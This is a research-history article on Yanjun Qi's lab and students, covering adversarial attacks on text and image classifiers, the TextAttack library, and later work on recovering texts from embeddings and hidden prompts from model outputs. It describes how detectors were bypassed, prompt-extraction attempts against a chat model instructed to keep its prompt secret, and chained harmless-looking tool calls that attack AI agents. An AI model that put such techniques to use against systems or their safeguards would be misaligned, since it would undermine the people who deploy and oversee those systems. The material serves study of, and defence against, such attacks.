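# Yanjun Qi's influence through her students and collaborators, from TextAttack to model inversion and AI forecasting

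## Yanjun Qi's lab and its early work on fooling classifiers

Yanjun Qi is a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, where she has led the QData lab, a machine learning group, since 2013. Some of the group's research is on how small changes to an input can cause a machine learning model to make mistakes. Between 2019 and 2021, undergraduates in the lab built TextAttack, a software library for trying out such changes on language models. Two of them are now better known for other work, John X. (Jack) Morris for recovering text from what models output and Eli Lifland for forecasting AI. Whether their careers grew out of the lab's work depends a good deal on what the lab was doing before they arrived and who was there.

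Qi came to the subject from biology. According to her *Curriculum Vitae* (Qi, 2025), she completed a doctorate on networks of interacting proteins at Carnegie Mellon University in 2008, then spent five years at NEC Labs America, a corporate research laboratory in Princeton. She joined the University of Virginia as an assistant professor in August 2013 and received tenure in 2019. She spent 2021 as a data scholar at the US National Institutes of Health, and from January 2022 to February 2025 she was on leave at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, working on generative AI products. Since then she has held both her Virginia post and a position as an Amazon Scholar.

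### Adversarial examples, evasion attacks and query access

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into fixed classes, such as spam and not spam, or the ten digits. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, so that the model gets it wrong although a person would judge it much as before. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, put this formally. Take an input $x$ that the classifier $g$ gets right. A changed version $x'$ is an adversarial example if

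$$g(x') \neq g(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta(x, x') \leq \epsilon,$$

where $\Delta$ measures how far apart the two inputs are and $\epsilon$ is the most that the attacker may change. (In a targeted attack the first condition is stricter: the classifier has to output one particular wrong class.) The second condition stands in for the human judge, whom nobody can write into a formula. For images there are several ways to measure $\Delta$. One can count the altered pixels, take the largest change to any single pixel, or take the Euclidean distance over all of them, and a picture may be close to the original by one measure and far from it by another.

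An attack on an image classifier can start with a handwritten 1 from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 digits. It adjusts the grey levels of the pixels until the classifier outputs 2, while a person still sees a 1. For text, *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "this film has a special place in my heart", with "heart" changed to "herat". A reader takes that for a typing error, but a model that judges whether film reviews are favourable may no longer recognise the word its answer depended on.

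Both are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes an input so that a trained classifier misjudges it, without altering the classifier. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate which changes will mislead it most. In what the papers call a black-box setting, the attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Gao and colleagues regard this setting as more realistic, since companies mostly offer their models as services. Their example is Google's Perspective API, an online service that rates how toxic a comment is. Anybody could send it a sentence and see the rating, but the model stayed on Google's servers.

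### Who worked with Qi, and when

The dates below come from Qi's CV and the alumni page on her website, *My Research Team*, which differ by a year on when Xu started.

| Person | Position | Time with Qi | Work in the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weilin Xu | PhD student, with David Evans as co-adviser | 2013 or 2014 to 2019 | Attacks on malware classifiers; a defence for image classifiers |
| Ji Gao | Master's student | 2015 to 2018 | DeepWordBug, an attack on text classifiers |
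| Jin Yong (Jeffrey) Yoo | Undergraduate, then master's student | 2018 to 2021 | Thesis comparing search algorithms for attacks on text |
| Jack Morris | Undergraduate thesis student | 2019 to October 2020 | Thesis on TextAttack |
| Eli Lifland | Undergraduate thesis student | October 2019 to June 2020 | Thesis re-examining adversarial examples in text |

Evans was a professor in the same department and Qi's collaborator, not her student. The alumni page is reliable for dates and thesis titles but not for people's current positions. It still lists Yoo as a master's student, and it lists Morris at Google and Lifland at Facebook, where they went after graduating.

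Gao finished in 2018 and Xu in May 2019, so both had left the lab before Lifland arrived that October. Besides Qi, the clearest link between the two generations is Jack Lanchantin, a PhD student from 2015 to 2021 who co-wrote both the DeepWordBug paper and the paper that shares its title with Lifland's thesis. A smaller link was Jennifer Fang, an undergraduate who left in 2019 and wrote her thesis on visualising how DeepWordBug works.

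This work was a sideline for most of the lab's history. Qi's profile at the University of Virginia medical school, *Yanjun Qi*, lists her research interest as machine learning for large biomedical data sets, and many of her listed papers are about genes and proteins. By August 2025 she had graduated six PhD students, 15 master's thesis students and more than 25 bachelor's thesis students. Some became prominent in biology. Ritambhara Singh, who as a doctoral student built models that predict gene activity from chemical marks on the proteins that DNA winds around, is now a tenured associate professor at Brown University. Zeming Lin wrote both his undergraduate and master's theses with Qi, published with her on predicting protein structure, and later founded EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds AI models of proteins.

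Someone tracing Qi's influence without names already in mind would probably begin with Singh and Lin. Morris and Lifland are two of some forty students, and they attract attention because they became known, which makes them a poor sample. Out of forty able students, a few will become known for something, and in hindsight one can nearly always find a link to what they did at twenty-one. A fairer comparison would include those who worked on the same software and then moved to other subjects. Jake Grigsby, for instance, is also an author of the TextAttack paper, and most of the papers he then led with Qi were about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

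### Getting malware past a classifier

The lab's work on evasion started in computer security. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) asked whether an attacker with query access could get malicious PDFs past machine learning classifiers without expert guidance. They used genetic programming, a search modelled on natural selection. A program makes random changes to a malicious file and sends the variants to the classifier, which scores how malicious each one looks. A separate test runs the variants to check whether they are still harmful. The program keeps the promising ones and changes them again until some variant is still harmful but passes as benign.

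They tried this on two classifiers, PDFrate and Hidost, starting from 500 malicious files, and all 500 evaded both. The Hidost result is more telling because its developers had designed it to resist evasion. Under what they considered the strongest conceivable attack of one kind, the number of malicious files it missed had risen only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. Xu and colleagues traced the failure to the features that both classifiers used. These were correlated with malice in the training data but had nothing to do with the harm itself, so an attacker could change them and the file would still be harmful.

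Its inventors admitted that the test can show a classifier is weak but not that it is secure, since a cleverer attacker might succeed where random search fails. They also assumed that the classifier's operator would not react to the stream of variants. But the design had one great advantage over the work that followed, because one can check whether a changed file is still malware by running it. No such test exists for whether a changed picture still shows a 1 or a changed sentence still means the same thing.

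### Feature squeezing and the attacks on it

*Feature Squeezing*, which first appeared in 2017 and was published at a security conference in February 2018, describes a way to detect images altered to fool a classifier. The idea is that images contain far more detail than anyone needs to recognise them, and that attackers exploit the surplus. The defender makes a simplified copy of each input, runs the same classifier on the original and the copy, and compares the results. They should be about the same for an unaltered image. If they differ sharply, the system rejects the input.

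To compare them, Xu and colleagues take the two lists of class probabilities and add up the absolute differences:

$$\text{score}(x) = \lVert g(x) - g(x_{\text{squeezed}}) \rVert_1$$

The score is 0 if the two lists are identical, and 2 if the model assigned all probability to one class before squeezing and to another afterward. They set the detection threshold so that no more than 5% of the unaltered images in their training set exceed it. Since no single squeezing method works against every attack, they use two or three and take the highest score.

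The simplest squeezer reduces an image's 256 shades of grey to black and white. If an attack raises a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the squeezer still rounds it to black, which removes the change. Against one attack that spreads small changes over the whole image, this squeezer alone raised an MNIST classifier's accuracy from 0% to 100%. It does little against attacks that change a few pixels drastically. A second squeezer, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, works better against those.

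Together, the squeezers caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 86% on ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). The false alarm rates were 4%, 5% and 8%. The detector did worse against some attacks. On CIFAR-10, it caught only about a fifth of the successful examples made with the fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest and crudest attacks, perhaps because that method makes larger changes than the squeezers can undo.

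All of these figures are for an attacker who does not know about the defence. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested an attacker who does. The Berkeley researchers attacked an earlier version of feature squeezing by searching for images that the classifier would get wrong in the same way before and after squeezing, which keeps the score low. They found one for every image they tried, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The defence roughly tripled the average Euclidean distance from the original, from 1.38 to 4.76 on MNIST and from 0.21 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, but the researchers still considered the changes small.

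Xu and colleagues answered in the conference version, using code the Berkeley team had shared. Against their final detector, which had a much lower threshold, the same attack succeeded on 68% of MNIST images when any wrong class would do, and on 44% or 24% when the attacker wanted a particular one. They also objected that the attack could change any pixel by any amount, and that many of the images it produced looked unrecognisable or plainly suspicious. In a test on MNIST only, they capped the change to each pixel at 0.3, and success fell to 1% or less.

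The strength of the answer depends on how distance is measured. In their own experiments, when any wrong class was allowed, the adaptive attack's images were closer to the originals in Euclidean distance (2.80 on average) than those of the fast gradient sign method (5.91), which they had accepted as an ordinary attack. The order reverses when distance is the largest change to a single pixel, which was 0.79 for the adaptive attack and 0.30 for the fast gradient sign method. Many papers capped the change to single pixels, and there may be good reasons to prefer that cap, but it excludes the attack that beat the detector and allows one that changes the image more overall.

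The defence did not hold for long. In March 2018, *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* reported that stronger versions of existing attacks could get past the combined detector with little visible distortion. Xu, Evans and Qi had conceded that their method was not immune to an attacker who adapts. The main lasting result was a rule about testing, which He's team stated outright: a defence should be evaluated against strong attacks by someone who knows how it works.

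### DeepWordBug

DeepWordBug extended evasion attacks to text and is the direct forerunner of the work that Morris and Lifland joined. The usual mathematics of small changes does not apply to words, because a number such as 0.3 cannot be added to a word. Gao and colleagues therefore measured change by edit distance, the number of single-character edits that separate two texts. They also assumed that the attacker could only query the classifier. Their attack first finds the words that most affect the classifier's output and then misspells them.

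To find those words, it scores each one by how much the classifier's output depends on it. The most direct of the four scoring rules swaps a word for the token "unknown" and records the change:

$$\text{R1S}(x_i) = F(x_1, \ldots, x_i, \ldots, x_n) - F(x_1, \ldots, \text{unknown}, \ldots, x_n)$$

Another rule, the temporal tail score, is the difference between the classifier's score for the text from a given word onward and its score for the text after that word. The number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text, so the attack takes little compute.

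The program then edits the highest-scoring words. In each, it swaps two neighbouring letters or replaces, deletes or inserts one, so that "Team" becomes "Taem" or "Texm". This works because a word-based model has a fixed dictionary and treats every word outside it, including almost any misspelling, as the same unknown word. People can still read the text despite a few typos.

Gao's team tested the attack on eight data sets of news, reviews, encyclopedia entries, questions and spam, allowing up to 30 edits per text. Accuracy fell by an average of 68% for a word-based model and 48% for a character-based one. These are relative falls. On one set of news items, for example, the word-based model's accuracy dropped from 90.5% to 21.3%. Misspelling words at random lowered that model's accuracy by only 7% on average, which suggests that most of the effect comes from the scoring. A rival method that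 picked words using full access to the model's internals lowered it by 16%. That figure may be too low, because the paper reports a 10% drop for the news items where its own accuracies imply 46%. If the accuracies are right, the rival's average is about 21%, still far below DeepWordBug's 68%. Most of the altered texts also fooled other models that had not been used to create them.

DeepWordBug can make up to thirty edits, one per word. That is about 16% of the words in a typical email in the spam collection, the case the paper mentions, but nearly three quarters of the words in a typical news item, since those average 41 words. The algorithm as printed keeps editing until it reaches the limit, even after the classifier errs. Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, complained that DeepWordBug produces little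 besides misspellings and that too many of them can destroy a text's meaning. That seems right for short texts with all thirty edits, but it matters less with fewer edits, and Gao's team found that many examples already fooled the classifier with five. A spelling checker might also defeat the attack, and *Feature Squeezing* had already pointed to spelling correction as a way of squeezing text.

A limit on edit distance restricts how much a text changes but doesn't ensure that it keeps its meaning. Preserving meaning became a central problem for TextAttack.

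### What Xu, Evans and Gao did next

Xu still works on the security and privacy of machine learning, as a research scientist at Intel Labs, according to Intel's page on Xu. Qi still listed Xu at Intel in August 2025. Evans also continued in the field at least until 2022, when Xiao Zhang completed a PhD under him. Zhang now specialises in adversarial machine learning at CISPA, the German security research centre. Gao had also worked with Qi on a defence for image models and on a theory of robustness, both in 2017, but has no paper with her after DeepWordBug, and Qi's CV lists no later post for Gao.

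Qi also extended this work to newer systems. The University of Virginia lists her as principal investigator on a National Science Foundation grant for research on adversarial examples in language from 2021 to 2024. Her ACL Anthology author page, *Yanjun Qi*, lists work with Amazon colleagues from 2025 on prompts that make chatbots ignore their safety training, and from 2026 on AI agents. The attack in the agent paper chains together tool calls that look harmless individually but are harmful in combination, and in most cases it succeeded more than 90% of the time.

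### The claim to test

For Xu and for Qi the continuity is plain, since the later work has the same subject as the earlier. For Morris and Lifland it is not, and the claim that the lab's work led to theirs needs three premises:

1. The person did the early work under Qi.
2. The later work uses something from the early work, such as a method, a tool or a question.
3. That something did not come mainly from elsewhere.

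Morris and Lifland both wrote their undergraduate theses with Qi as adviser, on the subjects of papers they published with her in 2020. In her list of publications, Qi marks the papers she mainly supervised, including DeepWordBug and the TextAttack papers but not the two papers with Xu and Evans. It is less clear how closely she supervised the work. Lifland was her student for about nine months, and Qi was on sabbatical in Berkeley from January to April 2020.

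Testing the second premise requires comparing the papers. The third is the easiest to forget. Researchers in many places had been studying adversarial examples in neural networks since 2013, and a student who learned to think about attacks and defences in Charlottesville could have learned much the same from the published literature or from whoever they worked with next.

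## TextAttack and the question of what counts as a valid attack on text

Someone can darken a few pixels of a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice, but a reader can see every changed letter in a sentence. People who attack text models therefore have to decide which visible changes leave a text the same in the ways that matter, and two teams that decide differently can report very different success rates for much the same attack. Most of what the undergraduates in Qi's lab published in 2020 deals with this problem, and they used TextAttack to study it.

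### Same spelling or same meaning

One common test of a valid attack is whether the altered text is spelled almost the same as the original. DeepWordBug applied this test by capping the number of single-character edits. But changing "this film is not worth seeing" to "this film is now worth seeing" replaces one letter and reverses the verdict, so a classifier that switches from negative to positive is correct. A limit on edits can also reject text that is still readable. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues mangle a line of Shakespeare so that "summer's" becomes "5umm3r's". The edit distance is large, but most readers could still make out the line.

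The other common answer is that an attack must preserve the text's meaning, and attackers who adopt it usually swap words for synonyms. That rules out replacing "not" with "now", but the same paper describes a task on which it fails. Suppose a classifier sorts passages into modern English and the English of Shakespeare's time. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. A valid attack must leave the correct label unchanged, and preserving meaning is a good way to do that for film reviews but not when the task is to date prose.

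Morris and Lifland's team left the choice to the attacker, who has to state it. In place of the single distance limit used for images, they require that a changed text $x_{adv}$ achieve some goal $G$ against the model $F$ and pass every one of a list of tests, which they call constraints:

$$G(F, x_{adv}) \text{ is true, and } C_i(x, x_{adv}) \text{ is true for every } i$$

The constraints can concern meaning, grammar, character overlap, or whether a reader would suspect tampering. Which ones apply depends on the attacker's purpose. A student disguising a plagiarised essay needs correct grammar. Someone who alters an illegal PDF to get it past a filter can leave the changes visible, because the people downloading it know why it was altered.

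### The four parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) presents a software library built around this definition. The library divides every attack into a goal function, which determines whether the model's output counts as a success; a transformation, which generates changes to the text; constraints, which filter out invalid changes; and a search method, which selects the changes to try and their order.

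The TextAttack paper uses the example "Perfect performance by the actor", which a classifier based on BERT, a language model from Google, rated positive with 99% confidence. The attack is TextFooler, whose lead developer, Di Jin of MIT, also co-wrote the TextAttack paper. Its goal function counts any label except "positive" as a success. Its search method ranks the words much as DeepWordBug does, but by deleting each one in turn, and starts with the most important. If that is "perfect", the transformation looks up its nearest neighbours in a table of word embeddings, adjusted so that synonyms are close together and antonyms far apart. The constraints then discard candidates that are a different part of speech or too far from the original word, and use a sentence encoder to check that the whole sentence still has a similar embedding. "Spotless" passes these checks, and the classifier rates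 "Spotless performance by the actor" negative with a confidence that rounds to 100%. If no substitute had worked, the search would have kept the one that most reduced the classifier's confidence in "positive" and gone on to the next word.

Researchers had previously released each attack in its own code, if they released any, and anyone who wanted to compare two attacks often had to rewrite one of them. Yet many attacks share parts. Of the 16 that the team rebuilt, eight use the same basic search method, including DeepWordBug and TextFooler. Four of them show how the parts recombine:

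| Attack | Transformation | Constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Misspellings | Edit distance | Greedy, after ranking the words |
| GeneticAttack | Synonyms from word embeddings | Share of words changed, fit with context, word similarity | Genetic algorithm |
| TextFooler | Synonyms from word embeddings | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, after ranking the words |
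| PSO | Related words from HowNet, a dictionary of word meanings | None of its own | Particle swarm |

(All 16 also leave very common words such as "the" alone.)

The rebuilt attacks did not always reproduce the published figures. TextFooler came close, fooling BERT on 88.7% of one-sentence film reviews, compared with a published 86.7%. The genetic algorithm reached 73% on longer reviews, where its inventors had reported 97%. Morris and colleagues had expected a lower figure because they used a later version with stricter language checks. Researchers who compare attacks inside TextAttack are therefore comparing TextAttack's versions of them, which is still better than comparing numbers from papers that used different models and texts.

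### Asking people

*Reevaluating* checked whether successful attacks by TextFooler and GeneticAttack met the standards their inventors had set. For each attack on each data set, ten crowd workers judged each of 100 successful examples. They compared the original and altered texts side by side and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The team wanted an average of at least 4, which stood for "agree", but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. These averages do not show what share of the examples lost their meaning, but some clearly did, such as one in which TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

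The team checked grammar with LanguageTool, an automatic proofreader. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's, or 38% overall. Many were mistakes that people seldom make. "A" before a plural noun, as in "a grates, lanky flick", occurred 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions. In a third test, workers guessed whether film reviews were real or computer-altered. They were right 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

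*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced GeneticAttack, also reported a human study in which people found the altered texts similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues attributed results of this kind to the word "similar", since people will call two passages similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. That seems plausible, and a separate evaluation, *Elephant in the Room* (2020), supports their doubts about the attacks. It found that most attacks fooled their target classifiers, but the language was often unnatural and the original label often no longer fitted.

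The team then tightened the constraints until people were satisfied. Attacks compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. TextFooler had accepted any substitute with a similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word. After asking people about pairs of words, the team raised this to 0.9. They then generated examples at five levels of sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99. At 0.98, judges on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. The team also used LanguageTool to reject any change that introduced an error.

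With these settings, the average ratings for meaning rose to about 4 on all three data sets the team tested with people, and judges spotted altered reviews only 59% of the time. But the attack's success rate on five data sets fell from between 85% and 95% to between 5% and 15%. Almost all of this drop came from the limits on similarity, especially the limit on word similarity. When the team removed that limit and kept the others, the success rate rose to between 53% and 87%. Removing the grammar check changed it by less than two percentage points.

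*Reevaluating* concludes that models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. That may be too generous to the models. A threshold that gives good examples on average also throws out some good ones. Among ten randomly chosen attacks that the paper prints, TextFooler fooled BERT by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which most readers would probably accept, and the stricter version found nothing for that review. It did, on the other hand, let "some clever bits" become "some clever traits". So part of the fall comes from removing false successes and part from searching a smaller space, and the rate for honest synonym swaps probably lies somewhere between the two sets of figures. (Morris soon took up the failings of such filters in another paper, "Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples".)

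### Choosing a search method

An attacker cannot simply try everything. If a text has $W$ words and each has $T$ possible substitutes, the number of altered texts is

$$(T+1)^W - 1$$

because each word can stay as it is or take any of its substitutes. For ten words with 50 substitutes each, that is $51^{10} - 1$, or about $10^{17}$. A greedy search that ranks the words first needs ten queries for the ranking and then at most 50 for each word, 510 in all. A plain greedy search, which tries every remaining position before each swap, could need 2,750.

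Researchers who proposed new attacks tended to present the search method as their main contribution while also changing the constraints. TextFooler, for example, reported higher success than GeneticAttack, but it also accepted looser synonyms. *Reevaluating* used TextAttack to run both search methods under TextFooler's constraints, and the genetic algorithm succeeded on 95% of film reviews, compared with 91% for TextFooler's greedy search. TextFooler's reported advantage had come from its looser constraints, though its search needed far fewer queries, 77 per text compared with more than 3,000 for the genetic algorithm.

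Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, made this into a systematic benchmark. They fixed three search spaces, each a combination of a source of substitutes and a set of constraints, and ran every search method in all three. The targets were BERT and an older type of neural network, on Yelp reviews, film reviews and pairs of sentences where the model judges whether one follows from the other. Beam search, one of the methods, works like plain greedy search but carries forward several of the best texts at each step, here eight. Particle swarm optimisation keeps a population of 60 texts and mixes each with the best ones found so far. The results for BERT on Yelp reviews, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets, were:

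| Search method | Word embeddings | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |
| Words ranked by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
| Plain greedy | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.3% (11,015) | 62.1% (8,257) |
| Beam search | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
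| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, where it needs few enough queries to be practical. For longer texts, or when time is short, they recommend ranking the words first. Someone who wants the highest success rate on long texts, however many queries it takes, can use beam search or particle swarm, but across the benchmark particle swarm typically needed about six times as many queries as beam search for a gain of 1.2%. The genetic algorithm performed poorly, using more queries than beam search in 11 of 15 comparisons and achieving a higher success rate in one.

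The gap between the best and worst search methods is at most 24 percentage points in any column of the table, while the gap between search spaces is more than 40 in every row. In these results, then, the choice of which substitutes to allow matters more than the search method. It is also unclear whether the high HowNet figures reflect good examples. The team assumed that HowNet's substitutes were close in meaning because they came from a curated source, and used an automatic similarity score to check the whole text.

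### Training models on the attacks

Researchers usually generate adversarial examples to train models on them, hoping the models will then resist later attacks. The *Reevaluating* team had tried adding 7,382 examples from TextFooler, or 825 from their stricter version of it, to a training set of film reviews, but neither addition made BERT significantly more robust.

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, returned to the problem with a faster attack called A2T. Training minimises the model's error on ordinary texts and on attacked versions of them together:

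$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[ L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha L(\theta, A(\theta, x, y), y) \right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $L$ is its error, $A$ is the attack and $y$ is the correct label. They set $\alpha$, the weight on the second term, to 1. Since $A$ depends on $\theta$, the examples have to change as the model learns. A2T makes new ones before each pass through the data, whereas the earlier experiment added a fixed batch, and this may be why the results differ.

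To make that practical, Yoo and Qi ranked words with a single calculation inside the model, whereas TextFooler reruns the model for every word it deletes. They also chose a smaller sentence encoder and attacked only about a fifth of the training texts in each pass. Attacking 1,000 long film reviews took A2T 5,988 seconds and TextFooler 17,268.

Training BERT with A2T cut the A2T attack's success rate on long film reviews from 42.9% to 12.7%. Training with A2T or a variant of it also lowered the success rates of four attacks by other researchers in 59 of 64 comparisons, but many of the reductions were small. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 66% on long film reviews and from 91.6% to 90.6% on short ones, and rose by two points on Yelp reviews. Accuracy on ordinary reviews improved by about half a point at most.

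The variant took its substitutes from BERT's guesses at a missing word, and training with it usually made models less accurate on ordinary text. Yoo and Qi attributed this to substitutes that fit the sentence but change its meaning, which teaches the model wrong labels. TextFooler's remaining successful attacks may also have changed the meaning of the text, because Yoo and Qi tested against its original version, with the loose constraints that people had judged inadequate.

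### Authorship and current use

Morris was first author and Lifland second author of the TextAttack paper and *Reevaluating*. Yoo was first author of the A2T paper and of the search benchmark, on which Lifland was third author. Morris and Yoo shared first authorship of *TextAttack: Lessons learned in designing Python frameworks for NLP* (2020). Author order is a rough guide at best, because *Reevaluating* and the search benchmark both include notes of equal contribution. Still, Yoo led as many of these five papers as Morris did, and is much less well known.

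As of August 2026, TextAttack's page in the main index of Python software lists much the same uses as in 2020: running attacks to understand a model better, developing new attacks, enlarging a data set with altered copies of its texts, and training a model. TextAttack's documentation now includes A2T among the ready-made attacks.

### Was it the first package for jailbreaking?

The notes to The Information Bottleneck's *EP12* (2025), a podcast episode with Morris, call TextAttack "the first software package for LLM jailbreaking", though the phrase may be the hosts' and not his. Jailbreaking means prompting a chatbot to produce material its developers trained it to refuse, and the 2020 library had no such chatbots to attack. It came with 82 trained models, many of them classifiers, and its tasks included translation, summarisation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its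 goal functions checked whether a classifier had changed its answer, whether a shortened text still got the same answer, or how far a translation had changed from the original output. None checked for harmful content. The paper lists GPT-2, the best-known text generator it mentions, among the constraints, as a way to test whether a new word fits its context.

A toolkit built for jailbreaking has different parts from TextAttack. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) combines twelve attacks on chatbots, data sets for measuring harmful answers and needless refusals, and software that judges the replies. A survey of attacks, reposted on Upcarta, lists TextAttack under word manipulation and puts jailbreak prompts in a separate category. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) claim in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* to have developed the first automated jailbreaking method.

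The podcast's claim is partly true in a looser sense. Both kinds of attack search automatically for an input that makes a language model misbehave, often with only query access, and a user could have given TextAttack a chatbot and written a goal function that rewards forbidden answers. Even then, "first" would need qualifying, because the TextAttack paper names three earlier libraries for attacking text models, all narrower in scope. A jailbreaker also has little use for the constraints, since a prompt need not resemble any earlier text. According to the more accurate 2026 speaker biography on AI Engineer's *Jack Morris* page, Morris "helped create" an open-source toolkit for adversarial attacks, adversarial training and data augmentation.

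## How Jack Morris went from attacking text models to recovering their inputs

Some of TextAttack's constraints rely on a sentence encoder, which turns a sentence into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. In 2020 Morris wrote a paper on how reliable these encoders are for checking whether an altered sentence has kept its meaning. Three years later, as a PhD student at Cornell Tech in New York, he showed that one can often recover the exact sentence from its embedding. Both papers are about embeddings, so the first may have led to the second.

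In the third year of his PhD, Morris returned to the University of Virginia to talk about embedding inversion, which reconstructs a text from its embedding, and language model inversion, which reconstructs a hidden prompt from a language model's outputs. The university's notice of the talk, *Inverting Language Models*, presents both as the question of how much a model's outputs reveal about its inputs.

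An adversarial attack runs the other way. The attacker has the text from the start and changes it until the output changes, whereas someone inverting a model has the output and wants the text. Inversion also differs from extracting training data. The text that comes back is one that somebody gave the finished model, such as a customer's letter or a company's private instructions to its chatbot, and the model need never have met it in training. (The older term "model inversion" is broader. It includes, for example, reconstructing a face from a face-recognition system, which can reveal what the people in its training photographs look like.)

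### Vec2Text

Companies that let a chatbot search their documents often keep the embeddings with an outside firm, which never receives the text. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, asked what somebody who got hold of those embeddings could read. They assume that this person has an embedding $e$ and query access to the model $\phi$ that produced it. The task is to find the text whose own embedding is most similar to $e$:

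$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x \cos(\phi(x), e)$$

Nobody can try every possible text, so their program, Vec2Text, learns to search:

1. A model that has learned from millions of texts and their embeddings makes a first guess.
2. The program embeds the guess.
3. It subtracts the guess's embedding from the target.
4. A second model, the corrector, takes both embeddings, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a better guess.
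5. The program goes back to step 2, up to 50 times.

One of their examples is a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first guess had the right name but described Gass only as an artist, born in Erlangen on 11 August 1974. The second had the right profession and year, the third lacked only a comma, and the fourth matched the original exactly.

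People usually quote Vec2Text as recovering 92% of texts exactly. That figure is for one embedder and texts of 32 tokens (words and pieces of words), or about 25 words. It also depends on beam search, which here ranks guesses at the whole text by how close they come to the target.

| Embedder and texts | Average length in tokens | Exact on first guess | After 50 corrections | With beam search as well |
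|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, Wikipedia | 32 | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| OpenAI's ada-002, web passages | 32 | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| OpenAI's ada-002, longer web passages | 81 | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

The texts in each row came from the same collection as the training data. On hospital notes, which came from a different collection, Vec2Text recovered 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of patients' full names, the more important figure for privacy. The names were invented because the real ones had been removed.

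The method's accuracy depends mostly on the re-embedding in step 2. When Morris and colleagues trained a corrector that was not given the embedding of its own guess, it recovered 4.2% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, compared with 52% for one that was. The starting text made little difference, since beginning from a string of random tokens still gave 50%.

Morris and his coauthors also tested a defence that added a little random noise to every embedding. It barely worsened search results and cut the overlap between reconstructions and originals to 13% of its former level. But Vec2Text had been trained only on embeddings without noise, and they acknowledged that an attacker who trained on noisy ones might do better. Feature squeezing had faced the same problem in 2017, when He's team designed attacks to get around it.

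### Recovering a prompt

A language model reads a prompt and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) worked back from those probabilities to the prompt. In their first experiment, which looks a lot like TextAttack, they swapped one word in a Wikipedia passage for a synonym and compared the probabilities before and after. An attacker would make this swap to try to change the model's answer. They looked instead at the small probabilities of unlikely words, which the swap still affected many words later, even if the answer stayed the same.

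Their method takes the logarithms of all 32,000 probabilities, cuts the list into 42 pieces, and feeds the pieces to a second language model as though they were words. That model was trained on a collection of 2.33 million instructions to write out the prompt. On prompts held out from the same collection, it recovered 26.6% exactly from Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, and 23.4% from the version tuned for chat. These two figures, the first usually rounded to 27%, come from the November 2023 text of the paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024. On prompts from two other sources, exact recovery was between 6% and 11%.

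Jailbreaking sometimes did better than inversion. Morris and colleagues also tried 20 handwritten requests for the model to reveal its prompt. On the untuned model, the best request, picked after the results were in, recovered 36.5% of prompts exactly, more than inversion did, but the average request recovered only 5.4%. On the chat model, which had instructions to keep its prompt secret, none of the requests recovered any prompt exactly, so inversion is most useful against a model trained to refuse.

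Companies that sell access to a model seldom show all 32,000 probabilities, but many let customers add a bonus to a chosen token. A customer can work out how far a token was behind the top one by finding the smallest bonus that makes it rank first. Doing this for the whole vocabulary takes hundreds of thousands of queries.

### Texts that fool a sentence encoder

The best candidate for a link to Virginia is *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, a paper that Morris wrote alone and published in October 2020. It points out that an attack on text involves two models, the classifier and the encoder that checks the meaning, and that either may be at fault. For example, Google's Universal Sentence Encoder gives "Two men are sitting down" and "Two women are standing down" a similarity of 0.93, high enough for an attack program to accept the second sentence as a substitute for the first. If the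 classifier then changes its answer, the program counts this as an error, even though the classifier was right. Morris called a text that fools the encoder a second-order adversarial example.

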